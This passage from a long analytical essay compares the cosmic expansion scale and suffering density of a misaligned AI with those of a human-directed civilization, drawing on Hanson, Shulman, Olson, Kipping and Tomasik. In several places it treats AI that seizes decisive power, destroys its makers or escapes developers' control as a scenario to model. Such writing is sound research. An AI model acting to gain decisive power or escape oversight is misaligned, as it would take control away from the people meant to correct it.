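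The same machine could enforce a limit on how far civilization expands. A complete ban on leaving the Solar System would be easiest to enforce because it would need a nightwatchman in only one place, but far fewer people would accept it than a rule allowing settlement within the Milky Way. Enforcing that looser rule would require working copies throughout the galaxy for billions of years, and one faulty copy could let a probe escape.

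Forethought lists serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules might be impossible to correct, and a single bug shared by all the copies would affect every colony. Monitoring would have to be extensive, and Forethought would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI could enforce only its narrow rules. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted out of contact. That would contain most disasters within one galaxy but leave the inhabitants unprotected against local suffering.

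An authority able to forbid expansion could also order it, and would last equally well either way. How far such a civilization spread would depend on the views of whoever controlled the authority when it became permanent. Olson concludes that people who oppose expansion but lack such an authority could protect the cosmos only by sending their own probes everywhere to stop others from settling. Their civilization would capture as many stars as any other but run almost no computation on them.

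### What surveys can and cannot show

The proposals come from a small circle of researchers and bloggers, so they provide little evidence of what most people want. Representative surveys can measure public opinion, but the answers depend on how far the expansion in the question would reach. Someone who supports a base on Mars may not want machines to take apart the planets of a billion galaxies. A survey meant to help estimate the scale of expansion would have to ask separately about the Solar System, other stars and other galaxies, and specify whether the settlers would be people or machines. It would also have to distinguish respondents who mean "not yet" from those who mean "never", because only the second answer implies a smaller civilization.

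Even a perfect survey of people today would miss the later generations who would decide how far to expand. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly, live in many more environments and travel between stars more easily than humans. If digital beings could vote, they would soon outnumber everyone who can be surveyed today. People who expected to live for millions of years might also care about a project that takes five million years to send back its first picture, while people today have no practical reason to form a view on it.

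Surveys of majority opinion are also a poor guide to how far a civilization would expand, because the same opinions can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose 95% of people want all galaxies beyond our own left alone. If each person received an equal share of those galaxies and could use it freely, the remaining 5% would still fill a billion of them. If the majority could impose its view on everyone, people would fill none.

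### From one planet to every reachable galaxy

All the outcomes below fit the definition of a human-directed civilization. The galaxy counts assume that probes travel close to light speed and use Ord's figure for the affectable universe, which implies more galaxies per unit of volume than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure does.

| Where expansion stops | What the civilization holds |
|---|---|
| Earth | Less than a billionth of the Sun's output |
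| The Solar System | One star |
| A hundred billion biological people, ten billion per star | About ten stars |
| The Milky Way | One large galaxy |
| 326 million light-years from Earth | About 150,000 galaxies |
| Everywhere except galaxies that might develop advanced life | About 13 billion galaxies |
| The physical limit | About 20 billion galaxies |

The power available differs by a factor of about 10³⁰ between the first and last rows. Across such a wide range, the largest cases determine most of the average unless they are extremely unlikely. If a human-directed civilization had a 90% chance of staying inside the Milky Way and a 10% chance of settling everything outside MacAskill's nature reserves, its expected scale would be about 1.3 billion galaxies, or 7% of the physical limit.

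## Models of competition between careful and careless colonizers

A human-directed civilization could settle only the Milky Way, or deliberate for a million years before leaving it, and still find nearly all the other galaxies available if it had no rival, but a rival could claim them first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a race for empty space and found that colonists at the frontier would end up devoting all their resources to speed.

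### Why the fastest colonists dominate the frontier

Hanson treats space as a desert dotted with "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. At the frontier, where every oasis ahead is empty, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R ÷ (C × A),

where R is what the colony can spend by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. A colony can increase G by growing for longer before it launches, or by sending its seeds more slowly or less far. All of these choices also slow the advance.

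Suppose G were 2 for the colonies in front. Some of them could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, leave fewer descendants, and pull ahead without dying out. Others could then overtake them by doing the same, until G fell to 1. At a stable frontier, a colony might launch thousands of seeds, but on average only one would survive to found a new colony. Any colony that kept much of its resources for another purpose would fall behind.

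Colonists in this position would be willing to put far more resources into making seeds sturdier. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A colony that needed to launch a million ordinary seeds for one to survive would need only 1,000 sturdier ones, so it could put 1,000 times as many resources into each.

Most colonists eventually fall behind through bad luck, but they inherit the same preferences and put whatever resources they have into catching up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks. The colonists use up the resources that support fast growth but leave most starlight unused because collecting it takes too long. A civilization like this would have an enormous expansion scale and a very small computing share.

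### The assumptions behind the model

The result requires that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. Colonists' values must vary or change, and colonies must be free to act on them. The race must also last long enough for the fastest strategies to pull ahead. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) also assumes that everyone has nearly the same technology, which no longer improves much, and that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one rapid trip. Hanson gives these assumptions together at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

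The limit on travel distance matters most here. Crossing 10 billion light-years in trips of less than a million light-years takes over 10,000 generations of colonies. If one type of colonist leaves 1% more successful descendants per generation than another, its relative numbers grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over that many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends probes directly to distant galaxies and reaches nearly every star in two or three generations, so the same advantage would multiply relative numbers by at most about 1.03.

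Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also asks how much speed a colonizer can buy by burning resources. If it turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²).

Using half the matter as fuel gives 87% of light speed, using 90% gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Dust and radiation eventually make further acceleration pointless. Since a small region supplies enough energy to reach such limits, Sandberg doubts that large-scale settlement would waste much of the universe. The exceptions are conflicts, and races in which colonizers launch huge numbers of extra probes hoping that one arrives first.

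### Racing first and building later

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilization with better aims could do almost as well as Hanson's fastest colonists. He imagined two civilizations that start near each other at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the stars with people leading rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as quickly as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start using their resources to create happy lives.

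Instructions for doing this would add almost nothing to the data a probe already has to carry, which includes an AI, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Orders about what to build later might add a billionth to that. They could be shorter if they only required the probe to obey further messages travelling behind the frontier. Data storage is only a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the Eudaimonians might travel a trillionth more slowly than the Locusts. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a smaller gap than random delays from dust or uneven distances between stars would cause.

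How much a small lag matters depends on how far apart the rivals started. If their homes are D light-years apart, a distant galaxy can be up to D light-years closer to one than to the other, and across the whole sky every difference in that range is equally common. Someone who runs t years late at close to light speed therefore wins a share of the distant galaxies equal to

½ × (1 − t/D),

as long as t is less than D. With homes 10 light-years apart and a lag of 0.01 years, the Eudaimonians get 49.95% of the galaxies at that distance.

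In an infinite universe, this penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind. In our universe, the event horizon is 16.5 billion light-years away, so the faster colonist can build up a lead only over that distance.

Hanson's model also requires values to vary, but Shulman expected them to vary much less in computers than in animals. A probe can carry several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct errors before it builds the next probe.

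Shulman responds to the problem of waste by arguing that the Eudaimonians would burn resources only while they gained more than they used up. Locusts left behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems for a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up. The Eudaimonians would make some such sacrifices early on, but would cut back as the universe filled up. A colony in the last reachable galaxy has nowhere left to expand, so it can keep all its resources. This saves a large part of the total, because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius.

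Hanson commented that this would work only for a civilization with a lot of foresight and self-control. It would have to compete as hard as the others for billions of years and then stop. Human governments would find that difficult, but the designers of a probe could program it to do so. They would need to do this before the first launch, and to be sure that the probe would still follow the instruction billions of years later.

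Hanson had reached a similar conclusion in the 2008 essay. A colony can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay put. Selection works only weakly against this. Since even a few settlers could fill a deserted region and then defend it, their choices would determine what most of the colonized universe was like.

### Values that cost something in a race

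Shulman's reply is an example of what Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, which Carlsmith takes from an essay by Paul Christiano, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for others. For example, a utilitarian could do exactly what a paperclip maximizer does until it is time to build either happy minds or paperclips.

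Carlsmith separates failures of this assumption from ordinary wasteful races. Two colonizers that want resources for later use both lose by burning them, so they would gain from agreeing to slow down. A paperclip maximizer could accept such an agreement because burned galaxies can't become paperclips, but a Locust would refuse because it only wants to burn resources to expand.

In a toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and divide a second in proportion to what they spend on reaching it. If both want to keep as much as possible, each spends half of its holding and they split the second galaxy equally. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, although each could have had a whole one if they had agreed not to race. If one player is a Locust that spends everything, the other does best to spend about 41% of its holding and wins only 29% of the second galaxy.

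This model exaggerates a Locust's advantage if both sides can already travel near the speed of light. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% takes 3.5 times as much energy but makes it less than 1% faster. The model fits better if extra ships can still win territory, either by fighting or by improving the odds that one arrives first.

The researcher Jim Buhler argues that concern about suffering is a particularly serious handicap. Buhler's "grabby values selection thesis" holds that the civilizations and AIs that take the most space will, all else being equal, tend to have the values best suited to taking it. This selection could happen between civilizations or between groups within one. Buhler expects competition within a civilization to matter much more, unless the civilization locks in its values early.

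The "upside-focused colonist curse" applies this thesis to suffering. If two groups both want to create pleasure but only the first minds creating suffering, only the first has a reason to spend time and resources on precautions. For example, if careless expansion produces two units of suffering for every ten of pleasure, only the first group counts those two units as a loss. The second group can use the time and resources it saves to expand faster. People who mind suffering might join the second group and try to make it more careful, but Buhler expects the group to sideline anyone who slows it down.

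The concerned group still gains eight units from each settlement after the loss of two, so it wants every star it can get. Its disadvantage comes from the precautions, or from a moral view on which the suffering outweighs the pleasure.

Buhler anticipates the reply that the concerned group could race first and deal with suffering later, and gives several reasons why it might not be able to:

- It must plan how to avoid destructive conflicts before it meets its rivals.
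- It must decide in advance whether its mines, factories and planning software may use processes that suffer.
- It has more to fear from errors or hackers that alter its values, since a slightly corrupted plan for happy minds might produce miserable ones.
- People who worry most about suffering are often unsure whether to colonize space at all.
- They may also feel more responsible for suffering they cause than for suffering they fail to prevent.

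### One-off delays and costs at every step

A careful civilization can do most of this extra work before its first launch. Once it has written a policy for conflicts, designed factories that don't suffer and built reliable checks on its values, every probe can carry a copy of all three. Shulman's argument about mass applies to these instructions as well as to instructions for creating happy lives. The preparation delays the civilization's launch, but its probes can fly as fast as anyone else's.

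A careful civilization may not fall behind during part of that planning time, because even a Locust would have reasons to wait. Sandberg calculates that probes launched a year later would catch up within a billion light-years if the delay made them faster by one part in a billion. Hanson likewise finds that, under fairly general conditions, the fastest colonists would not leave a star until growth there had begun to slow. A careful civilization could therefore plan while everyone's probes were still improving. But Sandberg warns that a weaker group might launch early and in secret because it would lose an open race later.

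A group that starts behind can also catch up by gathering more energy. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe directly to a star 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A direct probe from the weaker group would take 361 years. If the weaker group instead spends 7 to 40 years taking over nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive first, in as little as 214 years. This works only because the stronger group did not take those stars itself.

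Delays that recur in every colony are more serious, but their total effect depends on how many colonies a journey requires. Suppose that avoiding painful methods doubles the time needed to build a new swarm and launchers from 31 years to 62. If probes need only three generations to cross billions of light-years, the total delay is less than a century. If they hop between stars 10 light-years apart at close to light speed, each step takes 72 years instead of 41, and the frontier moves 43% more slowly. Buhler's argument is much stronger if probes make short trips, as in Hanson's model, than if they fly directly to distant galaxies.

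A permanent reduction in flight speed would matter either way. If a civilization's ships fly 1% slower, they reach a point a billion light-years away about 10 million years later, the same delay as debating for 10 million years before launch. Shields for living passengers could slow ships in this way, but rules stored in a computer would not. Protecting people at home would not necessarily slow the frontier either, although Carlsmith notes that frail humans might be a weak point that rivals could attack.

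The following table sorts the costs by when a careful colonizer pays them.

| Cost | When it arises | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to expand | Once | Gives rivals a head start |
| Designing safeguards | Once, then copied | Gives rivals a head start, with almost no extra mass |
| Checking each colony or avoiding painful methods | At every stop | Small with few stops, large with thousands |
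| Carrying living people or heavy shields | Throughout every flight | The lag grows with distance |
| Refusing to settle some galaxies | Throughout the expansion | Leaves them to others |

Better planning doesn't reduce the last disadvantage. A civilization that refuses on principle to settle some galaxies will capture less than one that takes everything, however fast its probes are. Concern about suffering could also be a reason to expand, if worse colonizers would otherwise take the same galaxies. Whether people act on this reason depends partly on Buhler's last point, since someone who feels responsible only for suffering they cause might still stay away.

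### Each controller with and without a rival

A misaligned AI, as defined here, already holds decisive power, so it would not normally be racing humans. Either controller, AI or human, might face competition from a civilization elsewhere or from a rival that originated in the Solar System, such as a second AI or a breakaway colony.

Without a rival, neither controller faces selection pressure, so any large difference in scale comes from their own choices. But to avoid rivals, a controller must also keep its own colonies from becoming competitors. Hanson expects this to be easiest while the home system is still growing quickly, because it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks away. Once growth slows, fast colonists near the frontier become very hard to influence from behind.

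When there is a rival, deliberating for 1,000 years can be harmless or disastrous. The table compares an AI that launches at the same time as its rival with a human-directed civilization that launches 1,000 years after its rival. It uses the formula above and assumes that all colonizers have equal resources, travel at close to light speed and keep whatever they reach first.

| Where the rival starts | AI's share of the contested galaxies | Human-directed civilization's share |
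|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100% | 99.99998% |
| A billion light-years away | 50% | 49.99995% |
| 10,000 light-years away | 50% | 45% |
| 2,000 light-years away | 50% | 25% |
| In the Solar System | 50% | Almost nothing |

By being cautious, the human-directed civilization would therefore lose very little space to a rival in another galaxy, but it could lose a great deal to a rival at home. It could recover if its later probes were faster. Probes faster by one part in a million would overtake the rival's after about a billion light-years, and more than 99.9% of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance.

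Institutions might cause longer delays than moral reflection does. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, considers a world with several superintelligent AIs. AIs that obey companies, armed forces or governments might never colonize space, because the people in charge oppose it or because it lies outside the organization's mandate. An AI without human supervisors would not need permission. Governments could remove this disadvantage by agreeing in advance when their AIs may launch.

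Many misaligned AIs would need to be careful too. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would spend time making sure its copies kept its goal, but it could skip safeguards against suffering and use painful methods whenever they were faster. Only something like a Locust, which doesn't care what its descendants want as long as they expand, could skip nearly all the checks.

Competition makes misaligned AI and humans expand to more similar scales when both are willing to take everything and can send probes over long distances with few stops. It may also make a human-directed civilization larger than it would be without a rival. The scales are most similar when any rival starts far away, because the humans can then finish planning without losing much.

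A less scrupulous AI reaches more space than humans would if a rival starts nearby and humans delay without gaining speed, or if human rules slow each of thousands of short steps. It also reaches more if winning territory requires continual fighting or sacrifices that humans refuse to make. In the most extreme of these cases, the AI might burn much of what it captured to stay ahead. It would then have many more galaxies than the humans but much less computation per galaxy.

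## Astronomical evidence on whether AI systems spread

If technological species often built AI that spread between galaxies, some of it should have set out long before humans existed. Astronomers should then see galaxies that it has rebuilt, or it should have dismantled the Solar System before humans could observe the sky. They have found no such galaxies, and the Solar System is intact.

In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart argued that nobody else exists in our galaxy, because nobody from elsewhere is here. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), Hart mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for ships carrying frozen zygotes. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler made the argument with self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence instead of colonists, and he later extended the conclusion to the whole universe.

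### Why a fatal AI would not explain the silence

One popular explanation is that AI kills off technological species before they can spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) discusses the astronomer Michael Garrett's version, in which rapid AI development ends most civilizations before they can live on several planets.

AI that destroys its makers can explain why we see no alien civilizations only if it dies with them or stays at home. Otherwise, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out, the AI could expand in their place and alter the sky just as much as they would have. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, adds that even if alien species usually gave up all material ambition, their accidents with badly designed AI could be among the largest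 phenomena visible in the universe.

An empty sky is therefore evidence that at least one of three claims is false, though it does not show which: that species like ours are common, that they often lose control to AI, and that such AI usually expands.

### Olson's model of expanding civilizations

Olson's 2015 model treats expanding civilizations like bubbles in boiling water. They appear at random places, grow in all directions at a constant speed, and stop only where they meet one another or where cosmic expansion cuts them off. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use three unknowns: γ, the rate at which species at humanity's present stage appear; q, the fraction of them that go on to expand; and v, the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. Then

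share of space still unoccupied = exp(−γqsv³)

expected number of expanders visible from Earth = γqs(1 − v³).

The constant s depends on the volume of space from which light could have reached us, and on when Earth-like planets formed there. The product γqs is the expected number of expanders that started near enough and early enough for their light to have reached us by now. A fraction v³ of these would have reached us themselves, so we could see only the rest through telescopes.

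| Speed of expansion | Share that would already be here | Share visible but not yet here |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of c | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% of c | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% of c | 73% | 27% |
| 99% of c | 97% | 3% |

Fast expanders would be visible only briefly before they arrived, because they follow closely behind their own light. If we ignore cosmic expansion, one that set out from a billion light-years away would be visible for a billion years before it arrived if it travelled at half the speed of light, but for only 10 million years at 99% of light speed. Seeing no expanders is therefore much better evidence against slow ones than against fast ones.

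### What a search that finds nothing implies

Olson and Ord conclude that a survey that found no expanders shouldn't change estimates of q at all. The survey would limit only the product of γ and q. If 10,000 species had appeared and one in a hundred had expanded, there would be 100 expanders, the same as if 100 species had appeared and all had expanded. Olson and Ord assume that γ is equally likely to fall in each of many orders of magnitude, so a low count can always mean that few species arose.

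We therefore can't use an empty sky to estimate the first factor in the accounting identity, the chance that a controller with power expands. Even a reliable value of q would not be enough, because q also includes the chance that a species survives long enough to build the technology for expansion, or an AI that builds it.

Olson and Ord lower q for a different reason. They use the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Expanders leave less room for new species, so the assumption favours universes where few species expand. It divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who began with equal confidence in q = 1 and q = 0.01 would end up 99% confident in the lower value. The search result does not change this shift, which only a successful launch from Earth would reverse.

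The same rule has a larger effect on speed, since it divides the probability of each v by v³. Someone who gave equal odds to 10% and 90% of light speed would become 99.9% confident in the slower speed. The volume reached is also proportional to v³, so its expected value would fall from about 37% of the volume within the event horizon to 0.2%. A perfect survey that found nothing would completely undo this shift, because slow expanders should have been easy to see. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanders existing astronomical data should already have revealed.

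### Kipping's intergalactic calculation

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) simplifies Olson's model to study how rare launches must have been. It assumes that each galaxy has a small, constant chance per year of starting an "infection", which then spreads at a fixed speed. Kipping uses "infection" to mean any change that stops new observers from arising in a region.

The share of galaxies that must have launched for half of all galaxies to be infected by today depends on when launches could have begun and how fast they travel. Kipping's cautious start date is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for evolution at Earth's pace. With that start date and a speed of 10% of light speed, one galaxy in 240,000 would be enough. If launches were possible from 4.5 billion years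 after the Big Bang, one in a million would be enough. At close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

The infected share of the universe is 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed and start date. The share is 99.9% at ten times the launch rate that half-fills the universe, and 7% at a tenth of that rate. In the slow case with the early start, these two rates are one launch per 100,000 galaxies and one per ten million.

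How surprising this is depends on how common technological species are. If every galaxy had produced one, only a tiny minority could have launched anything, because otherwise almost nowhere would be left for us. If only one galaxy in ten million had produced one, every species could have launched and 93% of galaxies would still be untouched. Kipping describes the required launch rate, about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years, as apparently fine-tuned. The rate looks fine-tuned only if species capable of launching arise much more often than that.

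### Rare life and the selection of observers

There is good reason to think intelligent aliens might be very rare. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord, argues that the paradox comes from overconfidence about the steps leading to intelligent life. When they include the real uncertainty about each step, they find a large probability that there is little or no other life to see. The lack of any sign of aliens then strengthens the case for an "early filter", the view that the hard steps are already behind us. If so, we have no sample of alien AIs to show us how often AI expands.

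Species like ours arise only where no expander has arrived, so each finds its own galaxy untouched, however common expanders are elsewhere. Our untouched galaxy is therefore weak evidence that expanders are rare. The absence of visible expanders farther away is some further evidence, because a species could live long enough to see one before it arrived.

How much the astronomical evidence adds depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The Center on Long-Term Risk combined a model of life's origins with a model of expansion and applied several rules for such reasoning to the same observations. Under the self-indication assumption, Earth's descendants would almost certainly meet other expanding civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. In the version that counts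 only observers in civilizations not yet expanding, the chance that there are no others to meet is about 85%.

An empty sky may rule out little, as one simulated universe from this model shows. About 7,000 expanders eventually appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they spread at 80% of light speed. By now they hold 22% of the volume, and their light has reached 35%. Astronomers in the other 65% would see nothing unusual. The median wait until an expander became visible from Earth would be 1.5 billion years. Yet only 2.5% of species at our stage ever expand in this universe.

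Kipping gets a similar result from a simpler argument. If observers arise in proportion to the launch rate λ, and only in space that is still empty, their number is proportional to λ exp(−kλ), where exp(−kλ) is the fraction of space still empty. This number is largest when 63% of the universe is full. On the self-indication assumption, seeing no sign of expansion is therefore compatible with expansion being common, and may even suggest it. Kipping cautions that there is no settled theory of such reasoning.

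### Machines that expand quietly

Machines could also have spread without rebuilding galaxies. Ivliev argues that a civilization with self-maintaining, AI-run industry in space would have good reason to send backups to other stars, but little reason to make them easy to detect. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed needs only 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough for about 10,000 star systems, roughly the number within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years.

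Searches for waste heat would miss machines that stay dormant for long periods, use little power and limit their own copying. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one such search, which covered 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. An AI that used half of a galaxy's starlight would also be below that threshold.

Ivliev still takes the lack of alien artefacts near the Sun as evidence that no old civilization of this kind arose close enough to reach us. This inference is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that searches for artefacts are underdeveloped, since a dormant ten-kilogram machine on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice.

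Quiet expansion could reach many sites and still add little to the total scale. If each of a billion sites stayed as small as the original probe, together they would weigh about as much as one asteroid 200 metres across and could run hardly any computation compared with even one star's worth of computers. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would have to use far more energy, so the waste-heat surveys test for the kind of expansion that matters most here. But they cover mostly nearby galaxies, and Olson argues that anything able to fill a galaxy could also leave it. If so, we should expect to find large groups of altered galaxies at great distances, rather than single ones nearby.

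### Misaligned and benevolent expansion look alike

None of these models depends on what an expander wants. Olson applies the word "civilization" to runaway AIs as well, and the only inputs to the equations are a speed and a starting point. Kipping's infected galaxies could contain paperclip factories or happy simulated people, since new species would not arise in either case. Waste heat indicates only how much energy something uses, and a benevolent civilization running many minds might produce more heat than an AI storing paperclips.

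Even detecting alien machines would leave it unclear whether a species had sent them on purpose or had lost control of them. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) notes that harmless scout probes could become destructive through copying errors over very long periods.

Expanders that leave regions with life alone, as in MacAskill's scenario, may be an exception. Our existence would be less surprising if such expanders were common than if indiscriminate ones were, so it is stronger evidence against the indiscriminate kind. But an AI might also leave a galaxy untouched for reasons other than concern for life, such as wanting to study how species evolve.

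The empty sky can't show whether a misaligned AI from Earth would expand further than humans would. The sky would be full if either AIs or biological civilizations commonly expanded, and it would be empty if life were rare, regardless of how far AIs tend to spread.

### What other civilizations would take instead

Other expanders would also change how much Earth's own expansion adds to the total, partly by reaching some galaxies first.

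Olson calculated how much volume a latecomer loses to a rival with a visible head start. Suppose astronomers saw a civilization begin to expand three billion light-years away, and Earth's probes left immediately at the same speed as the rival's. At 50% of light speed, Olson's formula gives Earth's controller 35% of the volume it would have had without a rival. The share falls to 6% at 90% of light speed and 0.6% at 99%, because a fast rival has already covered most of the distance by the time its first light reaches Earth. Earth's controller would also end up with less space in absolute terms at 99% than at 50%. Humans and a misaligned AI would lose about equally, as they would to any rival that far away.

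Other civilizations might claim the galaxies that Earth's controller never does. According to a 2025 estimate based on graphs from the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, they would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have claimed. The estimate falls to 64% under a more cautious model of how common expanding civilizations are.

Both figures depend on an unusual way of averaging over possible universes. A large enough universe contains exact copies of Earth, and under some decision theories, people should choose as if they were choosing for all their copies. The calculation therefore gives more weight to universes with more copies of us, and to those where our descendants would control more space. Crowded universes get most of the weight because civilizations like ours arise more often in them. Without the copies, the share falls below 50% in the first model and below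 1% in the cautious one. The 84% can guide decisions by people who accept this reasoning, but it isn't a measured probability.

The figure might fall to about 79% because stars would keep burning out until someone else arrived. It would be higher if a later species from Earth expanded in humanity's place. One critic objected that too little is known about the origin of life and minds to base large decisions on such estimates. The figure is also an average, and in most versions of the model, expanders eventually fill either nearly all of space or almost none of it.

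If the estimate is right, stopping early would leave much less space empty than it seems, because other civilizations would take most of it. Suppose a misaligned AI would take a billion galaxies and a human-directed civilization only 100 million. Without other civilizations, human control would leave 900 million more galaxies empty. If others took 84% of those, only 144 million would stay empty. The AI would still hold ten times as many galaxies as the humans, but the total number occupied would be 1 billion under the AI and 856 million under human control.

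## Expert estimates of suffering per unit of computation

If a misaligned AI and a human-directed civilization controlled the same galaxies and used the same share of them for computing, their total suffering would differ only if their suffering density (suffering per unit of computation) differed. Every existing estimate of suffering density is a personal judgement about which programs each would run, which of those programs could suffer, and how much.

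Suffering per unit of computation doesn't depend on how fast a mind runs. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. But a mind that runs a thousand times faster uses a thousand times as much computation per hour, which offsets the thousandfold increase in its suffering per hour.

Suffering per unit of computation depends on the kind of mind being simulated and how much that kind counts. An essay on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, estimates that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human 85 billion, so a computer able to simulate one human brain could perhaps simulate 28 cows. If a mind's importance is proportional to its number of neurons, 28 suffering cows count as much as one suffering human. If importance grows with the square root of that number, they count about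 five times as much. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of a future where today's mix of humans and animals spreads into space, switching from the first rule to the second changed the future's expected value from positive to negative.

### Four sources of suffering

Whether humans or a misaligned AI controlled the expansion, they would need worker programs to run mines, build factories and explore. Tomasik thinks robots that navigate and avoid danger much as animals do might feel something like stress or fear when things go wrong. An AI could switch off a robot's fear of injury, but the robot might still be distressed at failing its task. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that a superintelligence would need consciousness. In humans, consciousness accompanies new tasks that require attention, and a superintelligence might find very little new. Tomasik has some sympathy with this argument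 when it is applied to factories that are already running, but not when it is applied to research.

An AI's research could involve simulating minds in detail. For example, it might simulate whole planets to estimate how often aliens evolve. Tomasik reasons that an exact simulation would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so the AI would have to simplify, perhaps keeping fine detail only for living things. Simplifying could remove the simulated animals' capacity to feel pain. If it didn't, the AI could run far more suffering animals on the same hardware.

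The researcher Lukas Gloor expects an AI with compassionate goals to give up some efficiency to avoid suffering, for example by running fewer, less detailed simulations. An indifferent AI would not make this trade-off, so suffering in workers and simulations is more likely to be severe under its control.

It is harder to say whether conflict would cause more suffering under misaligned AI or under human control. Gloor thinks the need to model rivals and react under time pressure might favour sentient designs. Rival AIs might also threaten to create suffering to win concessions. Such a threat would be pointless against a paperclip maximizer, so it is more likely when at least one of the rivals has human values.

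People are also more likely than a misaligned AI to create minds as ends in themselves, such as companions, game characters or large happy populations. Some of those minds could suffer by accident, and a few people might make them suffer on purpose.

### Tomasik's two lists

In an essay written mostly in 2014, Tomasik assigned numbers to these sources for a typical rogue AI and for an AI inspired by human values. The numbers are in arbitrary units, negative for suffering and positive for suffering prevented. Tomasik calls them "made-up" and says the analysis has "huge error bars".

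| Source | Misaligned AI | Human-inspired AI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other internal processes | −20 | −30 | Empathy may lead humans to gentler designs, but their varied values may need more sentient helpers and continual computation |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 | Brains and ecosystems may be too complex to study without many detailed simulations; an AI would use no equivalent of anaesthetic, while empathy would restrain humans |
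| Extreme projects | −10 | – | An AI might spend everything on one strange question; most such projects would do little harm, but a few could be terrible |
| Wild animals | – | −0.2 | Environmentalists may insist on preserving nature on Earth and elsewhere |
| Simulations of nature | – | −3 | Environmentalists may want these too |
| Minds simulated for their own sake | – | −100 | Most would not suffer intensely, but there could be a vast number, including conscious monsters killed in games |
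| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 | Humans are more sadistic than most AIs, as well as more empathetic |
| Changing physics to create more universe | −100 | −70 | Either might try to make the universe larger or longer-lasting, but some humans might object to repeating past horrors |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 | Humans might make use of discoveries nobody can imagine yet |
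| Sum of the entries (not in the original) | −210 | −228.2 | |

Tomasik gives no totals, but the two sums differ by about 9%, far less than the uncertainty in any large entry. Changing the figure for minds simulated for their own sake from −100 to −80 would make the human-inspired AI the better of the two.

Workers and research together account for −100 with the misaligned AI and −90 with the human-inspired one, so empathy reduces suffering from these sources by a tenth. Most of the rest of the human total comes from things people would do because they value them.

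The entries for changing physics are large and especially speculative, since nobody knows whether any technology could create more universe. Without them, the totals are −110 for the misaligned AI and −158.2 for the human-inspired one. Leaving out unforeseen discoveries as well makes the human-inspired total −208.2, nearly twice the misaligned AI's. A misaligned AI with a minimizing goal might instead try to shrink the universe, in which case Tomasik suggests replacing its −100 for changing physics with about +50, bringing its total to −60.

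These figures measure total suffering, not suffering per unit of computation. The −100 for simulated minds is large because there could be so many of them, and their average suffering could still be low. The two sums can be used to compare suffering per unit of computation only if both controllers run the same amount of computation. If the human-inspired AI ran ten times as much, the same figures would imply about a ninth as much suffering per unit as under the misaligned AI.

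### Near misses

Neither list includes near misses, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. A near-miss AI that escaped control would count as misaligned, but it might create as many minds as humans would.

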